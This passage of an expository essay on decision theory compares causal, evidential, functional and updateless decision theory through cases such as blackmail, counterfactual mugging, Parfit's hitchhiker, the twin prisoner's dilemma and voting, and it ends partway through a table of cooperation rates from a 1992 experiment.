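In Joyce's version of the shooting case, the agent's choice and its outcome share a common cause that is not another copy of the agent's reasoning. The agent wants to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 because it would anger him, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all who shoot miss. Of people without it, 10% shoot, and all who shoot hit. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, so the expected value of shooting under EDT is about −16.7.

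Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion can't change what FDT recommends for a given set of beliefs and goals, just as it can't change the answer to a sum. It must affect the act in some other way. In the version they work out, a share y of people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever their reasoning concludes, and the lesion affects which of these they do. The recommendation matters only for the remaining 1 − y, and 20% of them have the lesion. The expected gain from recommending shooting is:

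(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − y)

This is positive if anyone's reasoning has any control, so FDT recommends shooting. FDT does not count the correlation between shooting and shaky hands because that correlation comes from the automatic shooters.

But the percentages in the story can't describe a population in which everyone else takes this advice. If they did, the share of people with the lesion who shoot and the share of people without it who shoot would add up to at least 100% in this version. The story's figures are 80% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. As in the smoking lesion case, the statistics must come from people who decide differently.

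What FDT recommends can also depend on how the agent draws her diagram. In Egan's button case, Paul wants to kill all psychopaths and has a button that would do it, but he believes that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares think it most natural to regard psychopathy as a disposition to act in certain ways. On that view, the output of Paul's decision procedure helps determine whether he is a psychopath, so he shouldn't press. If psychopathy instead controlled some people's actions by bypassing their reasoning, the case would resemble the shooting case, and pressing might be right.

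### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

FDT has more controversial consequences in ordinary blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage, demands $1,000, and threatens only people he expects to pay. Once he has made the threat, CDT and EDT both recommend paying. An FDT agent reasons that if she is disposed to pay, he will threaten her and she will lose $1,000. If she is disposed to refuse, he will threaten her only if he mistakenly expects her to pay. If the probability of that mistake is e, refusing costs her an average of e × $1,000,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing whenever e is below 0.1%, even after she has received the threat.

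Schwarz finds this recommendation insane. In his example, a blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 and will never face such a choice again. A defender of FDT says that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

The philosopher William MacAskill gave an even starker example in 2019. A player must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion times simulated her and put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right. It left a note saying it expected her to take Right, so the bomb is in Left. FDT still recommends taking Left, which will kill her, because if her decision procedure outputs Left, there will almost certainly be no bomb. FDT would recommend Right only if she valued her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

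Defenders reply that the procedure she follows nearly always saves $100 and only rarely leads to a death like hers. Critics judge her act in the situation she is in, while defenders judge the procedure across all the situations it might lead to. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also accepts that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes its recommendations rational. One could instead give a causal agent different goals. If she cares as much about her twin as about herself, she will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, she will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

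In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A reader objected that if every ancestor had been in the same position, the chain could never have started. Schwarz replied that he meant the link to the father was only probable, which avoids the contradiction. His example is a serious problem for the claim that FDT makes people better off, because having children makes the man miserable and has no effect on whether he was born.

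Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim only about "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends solely on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem itself. They haven't found a fair problem where FDT loses to a rival, but they acknowledge that fairness is hard to define. For example, someone might punish anyone who acts as an FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on acts, but an FDT agent can never avoid it.

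*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the idea of fair problems, arguing that critics would never judge other ways of making decisions so severely. The argument is reasonable when a critic invents someone who punishes followers of FDT, since a critic could do the same to any theory. But it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection that the two sides disagree about what "depends" means. Causalists don't think Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. If evidential dependence is what counts, EDT will often do better than FDT.

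### When do two systems compute the same function?

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a system computes. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. Whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on what the sign means in the foreign one's home country, and MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself settles this.

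The agent may need only a reliable translation between the two outputs. If 7,336 here always goes with −7,336 there, she can infer either result from the other, whatever the symbols mean. This seems to solve the calculator problem, but she should use only translations that she can specify in advance and test, because a sufficiently contrived translation could match almost any two systems.

It is harder to say how similar two procedures must be if they don't always agree, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs an account of this. MacAskill imagines a series of increasingly sophisticated predictors. The first might know only that Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box, while the last runs a full simulation. He says that FDT must suddenly switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing somewhere in the series. A sudden switch isn't a problem in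 itself, because EDT also switches when a predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But we can measure accuracy by counting correct predictions, and nobody has defined a measure of how far a forecast depends on a procedure.

Two agents can follow the same decision theory without computing the same function. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who each have a serial number and can't communicate or randomise. If at least one pays $1, everyone who doesn't pay gets $1 million. Suppose they use FDT to choose a plan for all the serial numbers at once. There are 1,000 equally good plans, each with a different volunteer. Exactly one agent pays if they all break the tie in the same way, but if they break it differently, several might pay or none might.

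### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

If FDT outputs "take one box" for a particular player, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 necessarily equals 7,336. To evaluate two-boxing, she must suppose something that could not have been true, which philosophers call a counterpossible. The same difficulty arises for any deterministic machine. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that takes an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer complains that another route would have taken 15 minutes, and the robot insists that it would have taken six hours. Nobody can check by observation, because the robot did not take the other route, and its program could not have chosen it.

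Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, takes up this problem and notes that even FDT's proponents admit they have no full account of counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares call it FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Schwarz has three specific worries about it:

- Mathematicians often suppose a falsehood in order to derive a contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime. If FDT's supposition works in the same way, then anything follows from it, including that the opaque box is both empty and full.
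- An agent who supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic has inconsistent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false.
- It is unclear what else would change. If FDT gave a different answer to this problem, its answers to other problems might change too, and it might then recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. People also seem able to work out how a predictor would respond to different choices. Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating can consider both outputs because she doesn't yet know which one is impossible. But the FDT formula also requires her to know what to hold fixed as she considers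 each output, and her uncertainty doesn't settle that.

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the difficulty is also philosophical. Taylor thinks there are no facts about what would be true if a particular program had given an output that it doesn't give. Because the 2017 formula requires such facts, Taylor concludes that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. The criticism is aimed at that formula, not at timeless decision theory or other related proposals.

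Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who one-boxes in this situation, which is an ordinary possibility because such people exist. This works well for a predictor that studied her, because if she had been a different kind of person, the predictor would have studied that person. It works less well for a twin in another room, who might have stayed the same even if she had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They replied that she would still have to imagine everyone who models her actual function making different predictions, which brings back the original problem.

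### Attempts to make the theory usable

In 2026, defenders of FDT tried to state it more practically. In one version, the agent starts with the act CDT recommends. She then looks for other systems whose outputs seem to match her own, which she might do by comparing source code, testing both systems on many inputs, or checking a predictor's record. She estimates how likely each match is to be real. If a match is real, she assumes that choosing her output also sets the other system's output. If it isn't, she assumes that her choice doesn't affect the other system. She departs from CDT only if doing so raises her expected payoff.

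With this version, she knows what evidence to look for and has a sensible default if she finds none. But it doesn't completely avoid the philosophical problem, because a causalist can accept that two outputs match and still deny that choosing one of them sets the other.

Another approach tries to define the arrows that FDT needs. An ordinary causal diagram represents, among other things, which facts become independent of each other once we know certain other facts. The same idea might apply to logical facts that an agent is uncertain about. To evaluate an output, she would forget everything that depends on it, set the output, and work out the consequences again. In ordinary blackmail, for example, she would forget that she had received a threat. But she may already know many of the relevant facts, so she would need a principled way to reconstruct what she would have believed without them.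 The proposal also still relies on intuition to draw the diagram.

### When the predictor's method is unknown

In practice, a player may not know whether a predictor runs her procedure, approximates it, or uses a crude statistical rule. Levinstein and Soares allow for this by letting the agent assign a probability to each possible diagram G:

FDT value of A = Σ P(G) × (FDT value of A if G is correct)

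For each method, she needs to know how much more likely the opaque box would be to be full if her procedure output one-boxing instead of two-boxing. Suppose she has the following credences, and that the approximation owes all its success to modelling her reasoning:

| Predictor's method | Her credence | Difference under EDT | Difference under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs her procedure, 99% accurate | 5% | 98 points | 98 points |
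| Approximates it, 70% accurate | 15% | 40 points | 40 points |
| Uses a statistical rule, 90% accurate | 80% | 80 points | 0 points |

If her choice isn't evidence about which method the predictor uses, the average difference is 74.9 percentage points under EDT and 10.9 under FDT. Both are far above the threshold of 0.1 points, so one-boxing is better by $748,000 under EDT and by $108,000 under FDT, even though she thinks the predictor probably ignores her reasoning. Under CDT, two-boxing is still better by $1,000.

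With these prizes, FDT recommends two-boxing only if she is nearly certain that the forecast doesn't depend on her procedure. For example, suppose she assigns a probability of 99.95% to the statistical rule and 0.05% to the 99% accurate simulation. The average difference under FDT is then about 0.05 points, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Under EDT, the difference is about 80 points, so EDT recommends taking one.

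She can't fill in the last column from the predictor's record, because forecasts based on age and education can be accurate too. To find out what the forecasts depend on, an experimenter could teach randomly chosen players a new way of deciding before the predictor studies them, then see whether its forecasts change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning about subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

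The player may also be unsure which procedure she follows. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT. Someone who has read about the theory and follows it only some of the time can't be certain of that, and a perfect model of FDT might be a poor model of her.

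## Should the agent choose single acts or a policy?

A blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay will leave an agent alone if he expects her to refuse. So a hidden link can connect his decision to how she would respond to a threat, even if she never receives one. Once she knows which situation she is in, CDT and EDT both ignore such links, because they compare only the acts available to her there. The alternative is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and to judge it across all the situations she might have faced.

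### Paying for a rescue that is already over

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

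Once she reaches the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, because the rescue is over and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. But if she knows in the desert that she will reason this way, she can't honestly promise to pay. Assuming the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, the average results are:

Would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

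Would refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 when she sees both boxes full. A player who sees two full boxes can take either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and she would take the $1,000 if the second box were empty. She then averages $990,010 if she would leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full, and $11,000 if she would take everything.

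Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are reacting to how the stories are told, or to the thought of betraying someone who saved their life. Avoiding that betrayal could also be a good moral reason to treat the cases differently. If so, the common view that the hitchhiker should pay gives little support to one-boxing. Schwarz accepts that one-boxers usually end up richer when the boxes are transparent, but still thinks it is rational to take both, since this guarantees an extra $1,000.

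### Paying after a lost coin toss

The hitchhiker's willingness to pay helps her reach the city, but in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the person who pays gets nothing in return. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails.

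| | She would pay after tails | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Average | +$4,950 | $0 |

Omega explains all this only after the coin has landed tails. The agent had no chance to commit herself beforehand and will never meet Omega again. CDT recommends refusing because paying brings her nothing. EDT also recommends refusing, because she already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can't be evidence that she will receive the $10,000.

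The 2024 essay *UDT1.01* distinguishes the link in counterfactual mugging from the one in the hitchhiker case. The hitchhiker's later choice is linked to her own past, and being willing to pay makes her more likely to reach the city. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice after tails is linked to what would have happened after heads, and she already knows that the coin did not land heads.

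### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying. Wei Dai introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by asking the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that can read its own source code. The algorithm receives an input X, containing everything the AI remembers and observes, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs the algorithm at various points. For each possible output, the AI works out how the larger program would run if the algorithm returned that output on input X. It then chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

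In counterfactual mugging, the world program has one run for heads and one for tails, each with a weight of one half. An agent that returns "pay" after tails loses $100 in the tails run but, if Omega predicts well, gains $10,000 in the heads run. An ordinary Bayesian agent who sees tails would reduce the weight of the heads run to zero. Dai's agent keeps both weights at one half, which is why the theory is called updateless.

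Dai's first version still chose one output at a time. A revised version, UDT1.1, ranks complete policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy, E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the starting probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, then looks up what that policy prescribes for its actual observations.

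An updateless agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability that each ball will be red before drawing it. Under the scoring rule Dai uses, the best policy is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities. The two approaches differ when something responds to what the agent would do after observations she has not made.

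Finding the best policy is rarely practical. Even if an agent faces only ten rounds, with two possible observations and two possible acts in each, there are about 10^308 policies to compare.

### Assurances, plans and coconuts

Philosophers were debating similar questions long before UDT. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. One has crops to harvest next week and the other a week later, and both would do better if they helped each other. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the help. The second will help only if the first sincerely assures him that he will return it, and he is good at judging sincerity. If the first farmer judges each act only by its later consequences, he knows that he would not return the help, so he can't give a sincere assurance, and both harvest alone.

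Gauthier proposes judging whole courses of action. The first farmer's best available course is to give the assurance and then keep it. Giving a sincere assurance and breaking it would be better still, but he can't plan to do that, because someone who plans to break an assurance isn't sincere. Gauthier concedes that, because people deliberate at different times, acting on good reasons can't always be expected to make one's life go as well as possible.

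In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier defended "constrained maximisation". According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the idea is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because this brings the highest utility one can get in practice from dealing with them. On this view, it is then rational to act on the disposition. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen discusses Gauthier's view alongside his own idea of resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if she later reaches a point where she would choose differently without the plan.

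Parfit (2001) objected that a disposition that was once useful can become harmful. Suppose a man has acquired a disposition to ignore threats, and it once saved his life. Somebody now threatens to blow him to pieces unless he hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, it is rational to keep acting on a disposition if its past benefits are greater than its future costs. This implies that the man should keep the coconut and die. Parfit allowed that such a view has some appeal when applied to promises.

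By Gauthier's revised test, the hitchhiker should pay, because her willingness to pay saved her life. But the test gives the loser in counterfactual mugging no reason to pay, because her disposition has brought her nothing. Under UDT she should pay, because what the disposition would have brought her if the coin had landed heads also counts. Parfit's objection also applies to UDT, under which the man should keep the coconut if ignoring threats was the best policy given his starting beliefs.

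### What if the mugger may be a fraud?

Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, but a stranger who tells this story is more likely to be a fraud. Suppose somebody is going to approach the agent. She starts with credence q that he is genuine and will toss a coin as described. Otherwise, he is a fraud who never pays anyone and always asks for $100. If the genuine mugger predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth

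q × $4,950 − (1 − q) × $100 = $5,050 × q − $100

Refusing is worth nothing, so paying is the better policy if q is greater than 100/5,050, or about 2%. If the genuine mugger's predictions are right only 90% of the time, the threshold rises to about 2.5%.

Here q is her credence, before he asks, that the mugger is genuine. The request is evidence of fraud, because a genuine mugger asks only after tails, whereas a fraud always asks. An agent who starts exactly at the 2% threshold should think, after the request, that there is only a 1% chance that he is genuine. That lower figure gives the same answer if she still counts the $10,000 as a benefit of paying, since 1% of $10,000 is the $100 she would pay.

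A reader of Nesov's post imagined an opposite agent, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let n be the agent's starting credence that she will meet No-mega, so that the chance of a fraud is 1 − q − n. The advantage of paying over refusing is then

$5,050 × q − $9,900 × n − $100

If q is 10%, paying is better only if n is below about 4.1%. If there are no frauds and she is sure to meet either Omega or No-mega, paying is better as long as the chance of No-mega is below about 33%.

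An updateless agent has to count No-mega even after Omega has appeared, because her policy determines what she would have received if things had gone differently. She counts the heads outcome for the same reason. Some readers replied that No-mega stops mattering at that point. That would be true for an agent who updates, but she would also stop counting heads and refuse to pay. As with the perverse predictor in Newcomb's problem, the updateless agent needs some reason to think that one of Omega and No-mega is more likely than the other.

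### Is there any reason to pay once you have lost?

An agent who has just learned that the coin landed tails can accept all these calculations and still ask what she gets for her $100. Nesov says she gets nothing. He even stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in practically every branch of a many-worlds universe. She therefore can't assume that many copies of her are collecting $10,000 elsewhere.

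Defenders of paying say that an agent who wants to be the sort of person who pays after tails has to pay when tails comes up. This is true, but it doesn't show that she should still want to be that sort of person, because the disposition is worth $4,950 to her before the toss and costs her $100 after tails. Critics and defenders of FDT likewise disagree about whether to judge an act or the procedure behind it.

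Another reader offered a more familiar comparison. Only two lottery tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks you to repay him. Paying Bob seems right, but there are reasons to pay him that don't apply to Omega. He spent real money on your behalf, he is a friend, and you may want him to do the same again.

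In a symmetrical version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay in both cases gains $9,900, and someone who would refuse in both gets nothing. A policy of refusing seems hard to defend here, since it does worse however the coin lands. But an evidentialist can accept this and still refuse in Nesov's version. In the symmetrical game, an agent's paying after heads may be good evidence that she would have paid after tails, so EDT can also recommend paying. In Nesov's game, anyone who refuses after tails ends up $100 richer than someone who pays.

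### Which starting beliefs count?

An updateless agent's choice depends on which starting beliefs she uses to evaluate policies. She pays if she uses her beliefs from before the toss, but refuses if she uses her beliefs from just after learning the result, because heads then has probability zero. An agent created after the toss, with the result built into its starting beliefs, would never have had a reason to pay.

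An agent who chooses a policy using her earlier beliefs can still learn about muggers in the ordinary way while counting both results of the toss. Suppose she once thought that honest muggers were as common as frauds, but has since met a thousand muggers who all turned out to be frauds. If she began with some uncertainty about how common frauds are, her best policy may be to pay at first and stop after seeing enough of them. Meeting a thousand frauds in a row is much more likely in a world full of frauds, so a policy for that situation should be judged mostly by how it does in such a world.

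A harder case replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega asks for money if the billionth digit is odd, and would have paid if it were even. The digit could never have been different, but an agent who hasn't calculated it might reasonably start by treating odd and even as equally likely. She has no reason to pay if her starting beliefs include all of arithmetic. If they include very little, she pays, but she also has to choose her policy before doing calculations that might have helped her choose well.

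*UDT1.01* objects similarly to the theory in general, because an agent may not start out very good at making decisions or foreseeing what will happen. Its policy will work well only if its starting beliefs already contain a huge amount of information about which predictors exist and how they respond, and the theory doesn't explain where that information comes from. The 2% threshold avoids this difficulty only because we assumed a short list of possible muggers and gave the agent a credence in each.

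### Could she just bind herself in advance?

Causalists can explain the appeal of paying without changing their theory. CDT would recommend committing to pay if the agent knew about the game before Omega made its prediction, just as it would recommend a contract to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Nesov suggests a contract under which she loses $1,000 to a third party if she refuses. After tails, CDT would then recommend paying Omega $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Without such a contract, as *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, CDT and EDT would both have her agree beforehand to pay but refuse when asked.

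Yudkowsky and Soares reply that commitments take foresight and can be burdensome, while an FDT agent gets the same benefit without them. They also think a good theory of rational choice shouldn't imply that people should stop following it. Some causalists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent's choices can conflict over time.

A causal agent doesn't have to foresee each game. If she can keep her resolutions, she can resolve today to honor, from now on, any commitment she would have wanted to make. Omega can then take the resolution into account in any prediction it makes after today. But CDT gives her no reason to extend the resolution to predictions Omega has already made, because it can't influence them. If Omega studied her last year and tosses the coin tomorrow, under CDT she should leave that game out of her resolution, while under UDT she should pay.

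Advance commitment gives a causal agent much but not all of the benefit of choosing a policy. If she had no chance to commit before the prediction, a causalist can say that she was unlucky, like someone whose house burns down before she has heard of insurance. Nobody would expect that person to start paying premiums for the insurance she would have bought. I think this is a reasonable defence of refusing to act as the agent would have committed to act, but a causalist who uses it must give up the claim that commitment can do everything a policy can.

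*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating these choices as cooperation with one's past self, which is a consideration from outside decision theory. This makes paying less strange, since people often carry out plans they no longer feel like following. The explanation works best for someone who actually made a plan. In Nesov's story, the agent's past self had never heard of Omega, so the only plan she can follow is one her past self would have made.

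### A thousand numbered agents

So far, choosing policies has mattered because a predictor looks at what one agent would do in different situations. It also matters when many agents each face a slightly different situation, as in the volunteer's dilemma that loops described in November 2026. In that dilemma, each of a thousand identical agents gets $1 million if another agent pays $1, and an agent who pays gets nothing back.

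Suppose first that the agents have no serial numbers. They then have the same information, so they must all do the same thing. Either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or nobody does and everyone gets nothing, so it is better not to volunteer. If they could randomise, each could volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%. Roughly seven would volunteer on average, and the expected payoff would be about $992,000 each.

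With serial numbers, the agents can do different things because they have different observations. Before an agent learns her number, a policy under which exactly one number volunteers is worth

(999 × $1,000,000 − $1) / 1,000 ≈ $999,000

When agents choose single acts, CDT and EDT recommend that nobody volunteer, and loops thinks that a single-act version of FDT would do the same. Each agent knows her number, and volunteering can only cost her $1.

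Caring about the average payoff across all the numbers she might have had doesn't help if each agent still chooses only her own act. If agent 1 expects nobody else to volunteer, she should volunteer, because this raises the average by about $999,000. But every other agent can reason the same way, and if they all do, all thousand volunteer and each loses $1. They need to choose the whole list of acts together, as UDT1.1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, although most of their paper uses single acts for simplicity.

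The chosen volunteer is much like the loser in counterfactual mugging. She gets nothing for her $1, and her reason for paying is that she would have gained if she had received a different number. If she already knows that the policy picks her number, she has no selfish reason to commit to it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai acknowledges that UDT avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has no preferences that depend on which person she is. Humans seem to have such preferences, and Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

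Even agents who don't mind being chosen must all choose the same one of the thousand equally good policies, and they can do so only if the way they break the tie doesn't depend on their own numbers. If each agent broke the tie in her own favour, by choosing a policy under which somebody else volunteers, nobody would volunteer. Agents could also choose different policies by accident, if some chose the one where the lowest number volunteers and others chose the one where the highest number does.

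## Should agents who reason alike count on each other's choices?

The thousand numbered agents know that they are identical. People and AI systems usually know only that they are somewhat alike, and have to judge how much that tells them about each other's choices. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A common version gives the player these payoffs:

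| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player's partner is a copy of her, or thinks so much like her that the two will probably make the same choice. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

### How alike must the players be?

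In his 1979 paper, Lewis turned the prisoner's dilemma into Newcomb's problem by changing the prizes. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or leave it. Each also receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves his $1,000. The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis favored taking both boxes, so he also thought it rational to defect by taking the $1,000, even against a very good replica of oneself. The same equivalence implies that an evidentialist who takes only one box should cooperate with a partner who is sufficiently like her.

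To see how alike they must be with the payoffs in the table, let c be the probability that her partner cooperates if she does, and d the probability that her partner cooperates if she defects. Under EDT, her options are worth:

Cooperate: 3c

Defect: 5d + 1 × (1 − d) = 1 + 4d

Suppose her partner matches her move with the same probability s whichever she chooses. Then c is s and d is 1 − s, so cooperating is better when

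3s > 5 − 4s, or s > 5/7

EDT therefore recommends cooperating if the chance that both players make the same move is above about 71%. With Lewis's prizes, the threshold is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. CDT uses the same probability that the other player will cooperate when evaluating either move, so it recommends defecting however alike the players are.

Expecting the partner to cooperate isn't enough to make cooperating worthwhile under EDT. If c is 95% and d is 60%, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 3.4. If c is only 80% but d is 30%, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.2. The partner is less likely to cooperate in the second case, but the player's choice is stronger evidence of what the partner will do.

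FDT's recommendation depends on why the agents' choices match, as it does with a predictor. If two sisters make the same choice 80% of the time because they reason alike, FDT recommends cooperating. But if they do so only because they share a temper that sways their choices whatever they conclude, it recommends defecting.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion without using probabilities. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers* (1983), a column for *Scientific American*, he defined superrational players as perfectly rational players who take into account that the others are superrational too. He argued that two such players facing the same dilemma will reach the same answer, just as they would if they were adding the same numbers. They therefore only need to compare mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, with mutual defection,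 which gives each player 1, so both cooperate.

This is the case where s is 100%. A superrational player will defect against a partner she knows is an ordinary player, because she has no reason to expect the same answer from him. Even two superrational players don't always cooperate with each other. If a lone defector received 10 instead of 5, their best shared strategy would be for each to cooperate independently with probability 2/3. They would then average about 3.67 each, more than the 3 they would get from always cooperating.

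Hofstadter thought that the same logic leads both players to the same answer, without either influencing the other. Critics call this magical thinking because one player's decision can't make the other cooperate, but Hofstadter didn't claim that it could. A causalist can agree that both players will reach the same answer and say that the answer is to defect. Hofstadter and the causalist disagree about whether a player may treat the shared answer as still open while she works it out. FDT and CDT differ on the same point in Newcomb's problem.

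Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends and colleagues. Each chose a single move to play against the other nineteen, for $5, $3, $1 or nothing per pairing, as in the table. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors won $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have won $57.

The result shows that his friends weren't all superrational, but it doesn't show whether their choices were correlated. Within one group, cooperators and defectors meet almost the same partners, so defectors are bound to earn more. To measure the correlation, one would need many groups, to see whether cooperators are more likely to be in groups where others cooperate.

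### Is a vote evidence of other votes?

A large election is like a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players. Each supporter of a party would rather stay at home, but they would all be worse off if they all did. Suppose a party has 4 million supporters and, without one supporter's vote, it is equally likely to finish anywhere from 400,000 votes behind to 400,000 ahead. She would pay $1,000 for her party to win, and voting takes time that she values at $10. Her vote has about a one in 800,000 chance of changing the result, so its causal benefit is about an eighth of a cent.

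Suppose that if she votes, she should expect turnout among the party's supporters to be one percentage point higher than if she stays home. That is 40,000 more votes and a five-point higher chance of winning, which is worth $50 to her. EDT recommends voting if the difference in expected turnout is more than 0.2 points.

How much her own choice shifts her estimate of turnout depends on what she already knows. If she began by treating every level of turnout as equally likely, her choice would shift her estimate by 33 percentage points. Once she has learned what about 500 similar supporters will do, it shifts her estimate by less than 0.2 points, and EDT recommends staying at home. The evidence must also favour her own side. If people in both parties think about voting in much the same way, her voting suggests that her opponents will turn out too, and the two effects may cancel.

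Neal objects that voting and the prisoner's dilemma both resemble his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which one forecast covers everybody. He concludes that people who care only about the outcome should defect and should not vote. Evidentialists will reply as they did to that problem. Their argument doesn't require the similar agents to be nearby, and some philosophers apply it to agents scattered across a very large universe.

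### What people do

In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people treat their own vote as a sign of other votes. They asked students to imagine supporting Party A in a fictional country with two parties. Each party had 4 million supporters, and 4 million voters were unaligned. Some students read that the election would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. Others read that both parties' supporters would turn out in equal numbers and that the unaligned voters would decide the election. Both groups read that the winning margin would be between 200,000 and 400,000 votes, so a single vote had no realistic chance of changing the result.

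Students in the first group were more willing to vote and thought Party A's chances depended more on their own vote. This fits the idea that people reason evidentially, because a supporter's vote was a sign of how the election would go only in the first group. But the first story also makes supporters responsible for the result, so some students may simply have felt a stronger duty to do their share. The students also only had to say that they would vote in an imaginary country, which takes no effort.

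In the paper's other experiment, thirty-eight students held an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then heard a lecture about two types of heart, one of which supposedly went with a longer life. Half heard that people with the healthier type tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and half heard that they tolerate it for less time. When the students repeated the test, most of them changed their times in the direction that suggested a healthier heart. Changing their times couldn't improve their hearts, so the situation is much like the smoking lesion.

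Only nine of the students admitted that they had tried to change their times, so it is hard to interpret the result as a considered preference for EDT. The students may have been deceiving themselves. A longer time is good news only if it reflects the condition of the heart and not an effort to get good news, so a student who noticed the effort would have had little reason to make it.

In a 1992 paper, Shafir and Tversky studied the prisoner's dilemma directly. Eighty students at Princeton played a series of one-off games on a computer against different partners, for points that affected their pay. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points each and mutual defection 30. A lone defector earned 85 and the partner 25. Each dilemma came up three times among other games. Once the student didn't know the partner's move, and on the other two occasions the student learned it before choosing. Over 444 such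 sets of three, the students cooperated at these rates:

| What the student knew | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| The partner had defected | 3% |
| The partner had cooperated | 16% |
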